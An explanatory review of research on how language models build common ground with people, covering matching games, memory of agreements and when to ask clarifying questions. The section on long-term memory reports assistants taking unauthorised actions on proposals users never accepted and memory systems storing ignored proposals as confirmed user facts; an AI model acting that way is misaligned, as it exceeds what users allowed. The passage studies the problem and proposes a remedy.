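The newest evidence comes from role-play. In one scene from *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The model plays a bystander who knows no Spanish, and a companion asks what the mechanics said. Each scene has a second version with a different object and hiding place. The score is the percentage of replies that mention the secret from the scene being played minus the percentage that mention the secret from the other version, so lucky guesses cancel out.

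Eleven open models averaged 67 points when the character couldn't understand the speech and 72 when the character couldn't hear it. One character complained, "I can't understand a word they're saying", and then mentioned a parking lot that the speakers had talked about. Yet when Zhang asked the models directly, most of them correctly said what the character could perceive.

The best commercial models rarely made this mistake, even with minimal reasoning. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored 1 point or less in the main tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored at most 5.4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 points on the language scenes with low reasoning effort and 3 with high effort. However, small changes could undo some good results. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description.

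These characters say too much because the model treats its own knowledge as theirs. An assistant that made the same mistake about a user would probably say too little, leaving out Mill Lane because it had already read about it. Zhang's experiments don't cover that case.

### Short alerts to people in a hurry

A speaker who leaves something out depends on the listener to fill it in. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested whether people would fill in what a machine left out. The 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers from four drones and clicked on any that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. Beforehand, participants received a briefing that covered either most of the coming problems or only a few.

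Half the participants heard a voice that announced each problem in full, in order of appearance, until it ran out of speaking time. The others heard a planner that took the briefing into account. If the briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, the planner might say just "battery low" and use the time saved to announce something unexpected.

People with the planner caught 85.8% of the problems, compared with 78.5% for the other group. Nearly all the benefit came in scenes with little advance warning, where the two groups caught 86.0% and 74.5%. The full announcements often repeated the briefing and then ran out of time. The planner announced 83% of the problems that arose late in a scene, and the other voice announced none.

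Participants responded correctly to 95.3% of the planner's short alerts and 97.9% of its full ones. They also clicked about half a second sooner after a short alert began, because it took less time to say. The 95.3% is lenient because "battery low" could apply to two drones, and a click on either counted. When an alert applied to two real problems, people caught both 70% of the time. The planner also differed from the other voice in which problems it announced and when, so the better detection can't be attributed to brevity alone.

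The planner was a purpose-built program with a model of the listener, not a language model. People may infer less from a chatbot's messages. Das and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which listeners read less into an ambiguous message when they believed ChatGPT had written it. The planner also had the exact contents of each briefing. An ordinary assistant has to guess what its user has heard and remembered, and a wrong guess may mean that "battery low" sends someone to check the wrong drone.

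## Building shared understanding with a partner

The people watching the drones couldn't answer the voice. In a conversation, someone who hears "battery low" can ask "drone 3?", and the speaker learns at once that the message was too short. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan built their 1991 theory of *grounding*, the process of establishing common ground, around exchanges like this. In their account, two people can treat something as common ground only after one presents it and the other gives some evidence of having understood.

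Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) explain in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* that evidence of understanding can be an "okay", a relevant reply, or just continued attention. How much evidence people want depends on what they are doing. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, contrast air traffic control, where understanding may have to be perfect, with small talk in a checkout line. People also try to keep the pair's combined effort low. Offering a rough description and letting the partner ask about it usually takes less effort than working out a perfect one alone.

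### How an odd shape gets a name

Researchers often study grounding with a matching game. A *director* knows which picture is the target, and a *matcher* has to pick it from a set. Many of these games use tangrams, figures made from a few simple geometric shapes, because the figures have no ordinary names.

Suppose the director first describes a figure as someone with a diamond for a head, both arms forward and one leg out behind. The matcher asks whether it looks like a person skating, and the director agrees. When the figure comes up again, the director says "the skater with the leg out behind", and the time after that, "ice skater" is enough. The matcher supplied the name and the director accepted it, so both know what it refers to. Someone who joined the game now might well pick the wrong figure.

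Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs described this process in 1986, and Brennan and Clark later called the result a *conceptual pact*. Pairs tend to keep their pact even when a more efficient name would now do. When Zeng, Brennan and colleagues ran an experiment with pictures of baskets, one pair tried several descriptions of a basket over two rounds and settled on "scary rodent" in the third. Another director identified a basket without describing it, as "the one we worked hard on last time".

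### How often models check

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted three kinds of grounding act: questions to clear up a possible misunderstanding, follow-up questions that ask for more, and acknowledgements such as "I see". They took conversations in which one person was supporting, teaching or persuading another, and had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each of that person's messages, given the original conversation up to that point. When a student in one lesson said she was like the president of her class, the teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead congratulated her and remarked on the responsibility.

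The table shows the percentage of messages that GPT-4 labelled as each kind of act, with people first and GPT-3.5 second.

| Conversations | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.9 / 1.1 | 3.1 / 0 |
| Teaching | 12.0 / 11.6 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 3.8 / 0.6 |
| Persuasion | 8.2 / 1.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0 |

On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain one of these acts. The acknowledgement figures exaggerate the difference because a message counted only if it did nothing but acknowledge, so one that began with "I understand" and continued for a paragraph was excluded. This counting rule less easily explains why the model asked so few questions.

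The timing was also poor. The researchers measured it with Cohen's κ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the model and the person made the same choice about using an act, and pₑ is how often they would have done so by chance. In emotional support, people asked a follow-up question in 28% of messages and GPT-3.5 in 11%. If each chose independently at those rates, they would agree about 67% of the time, mostly in cases where neither asked. The actual κ of 0.12 corresponds to about 71% agreement. Two people reached a κ of 0.36, so people also often disagree with each other about when to ask.

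Shaikh and colleagues trained the open model Mistral 7B to find out which stage of training was responsible, and tested ten versions saved during each stage. Fine-tuning on example conversations had no clear effect. During preference training, the model's agreement with people on when to use each of the three acts fell steadily. Changes in how often it used them were more mixed. The finished model acknowledged more often than before (19% of messages, up from 12%) and asked slightly more clarifying questions, so it was mainly the timing that got worse. In a set of Llama models trained on preferences from real people, the acts also became somewhat rarer.

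The data used for Mistral's preference training may explain part of this. Questions appeared in 18.4% of the rejected answers and 13.8% of the preferred ones, so the training mildly discouraged asking. Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask more didn't fix the timing. It asked follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional-support messages, 50% more often than people did, but κ rose only to 0.26.

### What real users have to repair

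Those were simulated replies from a model now several generations old. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) instead studied logs of real people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat, and compared them with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant.

Users of the AI systems corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages, compared with 3% for users talking to human assistants in MultiWOZ. The AI assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. In the ChatGPT logs, users signalled a problem at the first opportunity in 12% of conversations, but once they had signalled one, the chance that the next message would signal another was 30%. This doesn't necessarily mean that one misunderstanding causes the next, since a difficult request could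 produce both.

The best-known figure from this study is that language models were a third as likely as people to ask for clarification. It compares the AI assistants, which asked in 2% of their turns, with their own users, who asked in 6%. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked in 2% of their turns, so the figure doesn't show that a person in the assistant's role would have asked more often. The gap in follow-up questions is better evidence that AI and human assistants differ. Users asked almost 16 times as many follow-up questions as the AI assistants, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Even this comparison is rough, because MultiWOZ covers mostly bookings and enquiries, while people ask ChatGPT for all sorts of things.

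The researchers used the ChatGPT logs to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages. They trained a small model to predict from the opening message alone how the user would continue, and kept clear cases it predicted correctly. Depending on the case, the tested model should ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question, or just answer. Models from 2024 and early 2025 chose correctly 23% of the time on average, while random choice would be right 33% of the time. They were right 96% of the time when they should just answer and 2% of the time otherwise.

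Some of the answer key is debatable. "I need to remove a heart" plainly calls for a clarifying question, but "What causes tailbone pain?" is also marked as needing one, and many people would rather have a list of causes first. Shaikh and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 54% by telling it to ask a question whenever a similar prediction model predicted trouble. Since such a model had also selected the test cases, the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary messages.

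### Tangrams with GPT-5

The matching game measures how well partners understand each other. Counting questions and acknowledgements doesn't, because a pair could do plenty of both and still misunderstand each other. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs played 50 turns with the same ten tangrams, describing each figure once in each of five blocks. On each turn, the director wrote one description and the matcher chose a figure without replying. Both then saw the target and the matcher's choice, and they swapped roles for the next turn. The AI player was GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, and the 109 human players weren't told whether their partner was a person.

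| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | from 20 to 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 by the end |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | from 58 to 56 |

The human pairs shortened their descriptions as the game went on, as people have in such games since the 1960s. The two copies of GPT-5 were nearly perfect at matching the figures by the fourth block, but they hardly shortened their descriptions. They mostly listed shapes and their positions, whereas 68% of the descriptions people gave each other were comparisons like "ice skater". By the last block, the copies also reused about twice as much of their earlier wording as the human pairs did, which may be how they improved so fast. After one block, the matcher's context contains each description beside the right answer, so when the director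 repeats most of the wording, the matcher can look the figure up.

The mixed pairs improved about as steadily as the human pairs, but they started much lower and finished below where the human pairs had started. People often proposed short names that GPT-5 then didn't use. When GPT-5 was describing a figure to a person, it didn't reuse significantly more of a description if it had worked last time, whereas directors in every other combination did.

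### Why asking for brevity didn't help much

GPT-5's long lists of shapes seemed a likely cause, so Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they instructed it to use comparisons, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. The mixed pairs' messages were then as short as those between people, and about half were comparisons. GPT-5 also reused more of what had worked. With these instructions, 59% of its partners took it for a person, compared with 12% without them.

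Accuracy improved slightly, but the mixed pairs were still far less accurate than pairs of people and reused less of their wording. The short descriptions can't have been too short to work, because two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well with them. That result is less rigorous than the rest because it comes from the games the researchers used while adjusting the instructions.

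The remaining difference was between the partners. A short name works only if both partners see the likeness. If GPT-5 calls a figure "leaping dancer" and the person sees a man kneeling, the name is a worse clue than a list of triangles would have been, and the person may choose a different figure that does look like a dancer. Another copy of GPT-5 is more likely to see the dancer. Jones and colleagues conjecture that partners need shared ways of interpreting the figures before they can agree on names for them. The same pattern could also arise if GPT-5 perceives tangrams poorly and its copies make the same mistakes, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

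In the basket experiment, Zeng and colleagues also paired GPT-5.2 with models from other companies, and the results offer a little support for the conjecture. Pairs of GPT-5.2 averaged 77%, while pairs of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro finished at 50%. Pairs of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 finished at 63% when Claude was the director and 8% when GPT-5.2 was. So two models from different makers may understand each other even less well than a model and its copy, though these figures rest on at most two games per pairing.

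### Why AI pairs improved in one experiment and got worse in the other

The two experiments agree about people and about mixed pairs, but they appear to contradict each other about pairs of AI players.

| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 10 tangrams | 12 baskets, plus extras that only the matcher saw |
| Model | GPT-5, low reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning off |
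| Roles | Swapped every turn | Fixed |
| Conversation | One description, then a choice | As many messages as the pair liked |
| Feedback | After every picture | After each round |
| Accuracy, two people | 81% to 93% | 80% to over 90% |
| Accuracy, two AI players | 56% to 99% | 92% to 77% |

The pictures help explain why one set of AI pairs could improve and the other couldn't. Baskets have handles, lids and colours, so the pairs could identify most of them straight away from a long literal description, and at 92% accuracy they had little left to gain. Tangrams are all made of the same sort of shapes, so a description of the parts fits several figures fairly well.

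Feedback after every picture would also have helped the tangram players, since it corrected each mistake before the figure came up again. But slower feedback should leave a pair's accuracy unchanged, so it doesn't explain a fall of 15 points. Neither study varied whether partners swapped roles, so the effect of swapping is unknown, though people improved with and without it.

The transcripts suggest a more direct cause of the fall. The director had to work through the 12 baskets in order, and the order changed every round. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described baskets out of order or returned to one that the pair had already dealt with. The earlier rounds were still in its context, so it could confuse their orders with the current one. Other models similarly kept using a figure for the number of onion bags after the user had rejected it. In the tangram game, a green box marked the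 target on every turn, which would have prevented this mistake.

Reasoning probably matters too. When Zeng and colleagues turned on reasoning, AI pairs reached 92% accuracy in the fourth round with low or medium effort and 100% with high effort. They saw no evidence of common ground in these results because accuracy didn't rise steadily from round to round. That test seems harsh for pairs that missed at most one basket in twelve. A more serious limitation is that they ran only one or two games at each setting, and a single basket changes a pair's score for a round by about eight percentage points.

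So the conflict may mostly reflect how well the models keep their place in a list with reasoning turned off. Running the basket game with a marked target, with and without reasoning, would resolve much of this conflict. There is no conflict about brevity. The AI pairs in the basket game used about three times as many words as people in the first round and never became briefer in later rounds, with or without reasoning. Matchers often repeated a whole description before asking the director to confirm it, whereas a person would have typed "got it".

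Pairs of a person and a model still did poorly when they could converse freely. With GPT-5.2 as director and a person as matcher, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round. One matcher pointed out that the basket the director was describing was already in place. The director replied "Got it" but said the same basket was also correct for the current position, which caused another error. When the person directed and GPT-5.2 matched, accuracy started lower than in any other combination and didn't improve, although these pairs exchanged the most words.

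### Rewarding success and brevity

Nothing in ordinary training makes long messages costly to a model, except where human raters happen to dislike them. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, added such a cost. They had Google's Gemma 3 12B play a director in simulated games with four pictures, each of which came up five times. At every turn the model wrote four descriptions, and a second model guessed the target from each. Suppose the results were these:

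| Description | Words | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| "the man on the beach flying a red kite" | 9 | Right |
| "red kite on the beach" | 5 | Right |
| "red kite" | 2 | Right |
| "kite" | 1 | Wrong |

The method takes the shortest description that worked, "red kite", and trains the model to prefer it to any description that was longer or failed. The rule doesn't refer to earlier turns, but once the listener has seen which picture "red kite on the beach" meant, "red kite" is more likely to work. Reusing a few familiar words therefore becomes the shortest way to succeed.

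The researchers then tested the trained model with human listeners. During a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while listeners' success rose by 16%. With tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this model than to versions without the training.

Rewarding both success and brevity was necessary. A model rewarded only for success was more accurate, but its messages were longer and grew by another 7% during the game. A model rewarded only for brevity wrote messages so short that GPT-5-mini, playing the listener, guessed at close to chance.

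Names learned with a model as the listener also worked for people, which is encouraging because Qwen's best Wavelength clues suited Qwen better than they suited human guessers. But the person in these games could only listen, so the model never had to adopt a name its partner had invented, which GPT-5 had trouble doing. The games also used four pictures rather than ten, which leaves less room for confusion.

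### A puzzle that needs both partners

In a matching game, partners only have to agree on what a phrase refers to, but in the benchmark by Poelitz and colleagues they also have to keep track of what they are building. A helper sees a pattern of four tiles, which a worker has to build by choosing from 24 tiles. The same four tiles appear in four successive puzzles, arranged differently each time. In one version the helper can see the worker's progress, and in the other the two have only their messages. Forty people each played with GPT-4.1, half of them as helper and half as worker.

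Like human pairs in similar experiments, pairs made up of a person and GPT-4.1 solved more puzzles when the helper could see the board. But they didn't get better from one puzzle to the next. GPT-4.1 kept using full descriptions, such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", after the person had shortened them to "the checkerboard". One person had to tell it to turn a particular tile by 90 degrees, and repeat this in the next puzzle.

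The only new convention that took hold was referring to tiles by the identification numbers the software used. When GPT-4.1 was the worker, it mentioned these numbers, and some people adopted them, writing messages like "put ID0 on 0,0". This worked, but the person had to remember which number belonged to which tile or ask for a list.

Human pairs who lose sight of the board usually make up for it by talking more, with more checks and corrections. The pairs with an AI partner checked and corrected less. When one worker who couldn't show the board asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 said that it couldn't see the progress and gave the next instruction instead of asking what was on the board. After a few replies like that, a worker has little reason to keep checking.

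GPT-4.1 is an older model that doesn't reason before it answers. The study also included no human pairs, so the comparison with people relies on earlier experiments with somewhat different puzzles. The benchmark should be more useful than these first results once someone runs it on current models.

### Agreements in long-term memory

All these games fit in the model's context, but an assistant that works with someone for months often has only summaries and stored notes to refer to. *Frame of Reference*, by Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026), tests models with questions like "What was the color of the sofa in the second house that I visited?" Answering requires tracking which sofa was in which house, who visited each house and in what order. People answered 87.5% of a sample of the questions correctly.

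Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 38% of the questions about spatial relations in one set of dialogues when it could read the whole conversation. Its score fell to 26% when it was given a summary instead, and to 16% when it was given the three excerpts that a keyword search ranked most relevant. With a structured record of objects and their relations, it scored 34%. The models in this study were small and a couple of years old, and the best of them scored only 56% on these questions even with the full text, so much of the difficulty does not come from compressing the conversation.

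It is worse for an assistant to remember an agreement that never happened than to forget a minor detail. Suppose it offers to turn down all future sales pitches, and the user ignores the offer. A stored note may still read "User wants sales pitches declined". *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 160 scenarios of this kind, each in several versions spread over months of conversation. In one version the user accepts the assistant's proposal, and in another the user never responds. When the situation comes up later, the assistant should act on the proposal in the first case and ask the user in the second.

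An assistant passes a scenario only if it gets both cases right. One that always acts or always asks therefore scores zero, and one that chose between the two at random would score 25% on average. The table shows the percentage of scenarios that two small, fast models passed.

| What the assistant could read | Qwen3.8-Flash | DeepSeek-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 14 | 7 |
| Notes from the memory system LangMem | 23 | 19 |
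| A list of its own proposals | 9 | 7 |
| The same list, with the user's response to each | 34 | 41 |

The first row shows that compression can't be the main problem here, because the models seldom took account of the user's silence even when they had the full conversation. They did much better when the list explicitly stated whether the user had accepted. DeepSeek-Flash improved further with reasoning, reaching 73% in a separate run with the same kind of list, but it reached only 16% when reasoning over the whole conversation. The test didn't include any of the largest models, which might notice more on their own.

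Memory systems can make this problem worse. Chen and colleagues examined two complete personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, and found that when the assistants stored their own proposals that users had ignored, they recorded 86% to 100% of them as confirmed information or as facts about the user. Even a careful model that later reads such a note cannot tell from it that the idea came from the assistant.

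The proposed remedy is a separate ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, and what it covers. The software checks the ledger before any consequential action and can look back at the original dialogue. When Qwen used LangMem's notes, adding the ledger raised its score from 21% to 51% and cut its unauthorised actions from 44% to 8%. This test favours the ledger, because the ledger's rules closely match the benchmark's marking rules.

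Real users are rarely as clear as the ones in these scenarios. In a sample of ChatGPT conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users ignored 24% of the assistant's proposals and accepted 41% only implicitly. In further tests, assistants treated ignored and implicitly accepted proposals much the same. If the user answers the offer about sales pitches with "Thanks. What's on tomorrow?", she may be agreeing or just being polite, and the assistant would have to ask her which.

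## Asking questions and taking the initiative

Asking her would show whether she had agreed, but it would also interrupt her, and most people would not want an assistant to question them every time they said "thanks". A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to change what the assistant does and the improvement justifies the effort of answering.

### Eight flights

Suppose a traveller wants one of eight flights and the assistant has no idea which. Shannon entropy measures this uncertainty in bits:

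H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that she wants flight i. With eight equally likely flights, H is 3 bits, and it falls to 0 once the assistant knows the flight. The *expected information gain* of a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

EIG(q) = H − Σₐ P(a) Hₐ

P(a) is the probability of answer a, and Hₐ is the entropy that remains after it.

| Question | Flights left | Average entropy left | Gain |
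|---|---|---|---|
| "Before noon?" (four of the eight are) | 4 or 4 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| "The 6:40?" | 1 or 7 | 2.46 bits | 0.54 bits |
| "Anything else?" | 8, if she says no whichever flight she wants | 3 bits | 0 |

If a traveler is equally likely to want any of eight flights, asking "The 6:40?" would identify her flight if she said yes, but seven times out of eight she will say no, leaving seven flights. "Anything else?" resembles the vague questions GPT-3 asked in the early planning experiments.

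A yes-or-no question can gain at most 1 bit of information, but an open question can gain more. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024) points this out for the board game Battleship, where a player might ask for the location of the red ship's top-left corner. If a traveler is equally likely to want any of eight flights, and they all leave at different times, "What time would you like to leave?" could gain all 3 bits needed to identify the right one.

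### When to book without asking

Now suppose the assistant is 90% sure that she wants the morning flight. The right flight is worth $100 to her, the wrong one is worth nothing, and answering a question costs her $5 worth of trouble. Booking at once is worth $90 on average and asking first is worth $95, so the assistant should ask. If it were 97% sure, booking at once would be worth $97 and it should just book. In general, asking pays if

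Σₐ P(a) max_d E[R(d) | a] − C > max_d E[R(d)]

where d is a decision, R(d) its reward and C the cost of the question. The left side is the value of the best decision after hearing the answer, minus the cost of getting it.

The calculation changes if she can easily correct a mistake. If changing the booking is also $5 worth of trouble for her, booking at 90% certainty is worth $100 − 0.1 × $5 = $99.50, and asking would waste her time. The assistant should still ask before booking a ticket that can't be changed.

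*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that estimates these values. It lists what the user might mean, simulates their answers and corrections, and compares asking with acting. On household tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Asking often brought no benefit when users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, and the assistant adapted to this. Ordinary reasoning models didn't, and they asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to flight booking, shopping and medical diagnosis, where the rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives.

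### Facts that change the plan

The rule for when to ask doesn't include information gain. Learning whether the traveller prefers a window or an aisle seat could provide a full bit of information, but it won't help the assistant choose a flight if every flight has both kinds.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask about the facts that matter in *From Questions to Decisions*. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning problems in which a simulated staff member knows facts missing from the records. In one problem, the model schedules rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. Only the first deadline changes the best plan, although the second sounds just as important.

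A solver works out how much each hidden fact matters:

regret = min over plans of max(loss without the fact, loss with it)

Loss runs from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that can't be carried out. A fact's regret is the worst loss the safest plan risks when the planner doesn't know whether the fact holds. The regret can be zero even for a fact that lowers profit. In a sweet-making problem, a rise in the price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so the planner doesn't need to ask about it.

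| Model | Questions per problem | First plans that could not be carried out | Average loss of first plan | Loss when told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The last two columns show that most of the trouble came from missing facts rather than poor planning. Before submitting a plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar-looking but irrelevant facts.

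That small difference is less damning than it seems, because the solver assesses whether each fact matters using the actual answer. A planner who asks when vehicle 2 has to be back doesn't yet know whether the answer will be 10:40, which is harmless, or 9:00, which could affect the plan. Even an ideal questioner would learn some facts that turned out not to matter. The rules also prevent the staff member from answering "Any other constraints?", while a real dispatcher might well respond with both deadlines.

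GPT-6.1 Sol's early stopping is harder to justify. On the harder routing and scheduling problems, it asked fewer than five questions on average, although the staff member could send up to 15 messages, and its first plans had an average loss of 0.67. On a set of larger problems, it asked about 11 questions but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. The study doesn't show how well people would do at this task, because its human participants only answered questions.

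### Why chat models answer instead

Preference training does little to encourage questions, because raters judge a question before anyone has answered it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that raters therefore prefer a complete answer, even one that assumes too much. Their conjecture fits Shaikh and colleagues' finding that questions were more common in rejected answers.

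In an example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives a finished function that also deletes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other asks how the user wants the text split. An AI judge rating helpfulness preferred the finished function. A test of the code gave both replies zero, because the function was wrong and the question contained no code. The question did clearly better only when the researchers simulated the next few messages and scored the result.

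Failure to notice ambiguity only partly explains why models rarely ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, the newest being GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each of three films. When asked whether such questions were ambiguous, most models correctly said yes 60% to 80% of the time. When simply given the questions, they almost always answered, and even the Claude models asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. The recognition scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, since many of the models also called a lot of clear questions ambiguous. Answering was also not always a mistake, since listing the actress from each Annie film would be more helpful than asking which film the user meant.

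To benefit from asking a question, a model also has to use the answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) used the internal numbers of open models to detect signs of missing information and decide when the model should ask. These decisions worked nearly as well as ones based on the true labels, but the models did not reliably do better than when they answered as usual. Most of the remaining room for improvement was in how well the models used the user's clarification.

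### Rewarding what happens later

One remedy is to grade a question after someone has answered it. Zhang and colleagues simulated users who each had a different meaning in mind, let them answer each candidate question, and checked whether the model's next reply was right for each user. A question that led to the right answer for three users out of four scored 0.75, while a direct answer that suited only one of them scored 0.25. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. A version of Llama 3 that was trained this way and always asked first scored 36.5 out of 100 for correct answers, compared with 30.9 for a version trained with a conventional reward model judging its questions.

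This set-up probably overstates the benefit of asking. On unambiguous questions, where there was nothing to clarify, Llama 3 scored 31 when it answered directly and 43 when it asked first. GPT-4 played the user and knew the correct answer. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer, but the rest could still have given hints that a real user who didn't know the answer couldn't give.

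CollabLLM looks further ahead and rewards more than correctness. For each reply m, it simulates how the conversation might continue and computes

reward(m) = average of [success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement]

The average is over the simulated conversations. Success is a score for the final document, program or answer. λ sets the penalty for length, and another model rates engagement. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. In simulated conversations, the trained model's accuracy on hard mathematics problems was 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the prompted model, and its programs passed their tests 13% of the time, compared with 11%.

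The better evidence comes from 201 people who each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the assistants. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% sooner than those who used the original Llama, and they finished 15.6% sooner than those who used the prompted version. A prompt can make a model ask more questions, but it doesn't teach the model when to stop. One participant said the prompted version "asked me the same questions over and over".

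The trained model hadn't fully learned that either. On a separate set of questions, training raised the share of ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification from 16% to 53%, but also raised the share of clear ones from 10% to 28%. *CIGAsk*, a method described in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), therefore uses two rewards. One goes up if the user's reply makes the right answer more probable, which encourages useful questions. The other depends on whether the original request was ambiguous, which discourages unnecessary questions.

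### Too few questions or too many

Models differ a great deal in how often they ask questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each attempted 100 office tasks that left out some information, and they had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2's first question came, on average, 43% of the way through its work, when a wrong assumption may already have spoiled much of it. But the differences were small in *Wrong with Confidence*, a test from November 2026. Five models received questions that no longer made clear whom or what they were about, and asked for clarification or declined to answer 32% to 36% of the time.

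*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also tested what models do after the user has replied to a first clarifying question. It used 6,120 short conversations with six kinds of simulated user. The model was supposed to answer if the user replied precisely or refused to say more, and to ask again if the reply was vague, contradictory, wrong or off the subject. The table shows how often five of the ten models made the right choice.

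| Model | Precise reply: should answer | Vague reply: should ask | Refusal: should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 81.9% | 40.7% |
| o3 | 55.9% | 73.3% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 95.5% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 94.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.6% | 36.5% | 72.9% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, and more so as the conversation goes on. The table supports the first claim for the small Qwen model, but Claude and Gemini mostly made the opposite mistake. They asked another question more than half the time when the user had just given a precise reply, and usually did so even when the user had refused to say more.

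The evidence for a decline over time is also weaker than it looks. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 77.7% of the time at the first message and 72.1% at the second, but the breakdown by turn gives 56.9% for the second. That is close to the product of the two rates (0.777 × 0.721 = 56%), and the same multiplication matches the other nine models' figures to within half a point. The breakdown therefore seems to count a choice as correct only if the model's earlier choices were also correct. Such a score would fall even if the model were equally good at every turn.

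Luo and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and human raters score the models' questions from 0 to 5. The stronger models asked good questions when a concrete detail was missing, such as which person or place the user meant, and worse ones when they had to uncover a preference the user had only hinted at. The study reports no scores for questions asked by people.

### Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people in a game called Collaborative Battleship. A captain has to sink ships hidden on an eight-by-eight grid with at most 40 shots. Before any shot, the captain can ask a yes-or-no question of a spotter, who sees the whole board, up to 15 times in a game. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, and three models then played captain on the same boards, with GPT-5 as spotter.

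GPT-5 did at least as well as the average person at finding ships without wasting shots. It scored 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama 4 Scout. Both GPT-5 and the human captains asked about eight questions per game and saved some for later. The two weaker models used nearly all 15 available questions, and Llama 4 Scout tended to ask them all at the start. Between 15% and 19% of the weaker models' questions provided no new information, because the answer already followed from information they had.

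Grand and colleagues then helped the weaker models with probability. Software generated many boards that fitted everything known so far, turned each of the model's candidate questions into a short program, and ran it on every board. The best question is the one whose answer is "yes" on about half the boards. If one answer in ten is wrong, even that question provides only 0.53 bits of information.

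Better questions raised the two models' scores by less than 0.03, because they still aimed badly. They improved much more when the software also used the boards to choose the shots and to decide when to ask. It recommended a question if

0.95 × (chance of a hit after the answer) > chance of a hit now

If the captain's chance of a hit is 50% now and would be 60% after a question, the 60% is discounted to 57%, which is still higher than 50%, so the captain asks. With all three kinds of help, Llama 4 Scout beat human captains in 82% of comparisons on the same board, up from 8% without help. It also beat GPT-5 in 67% of comparisons.

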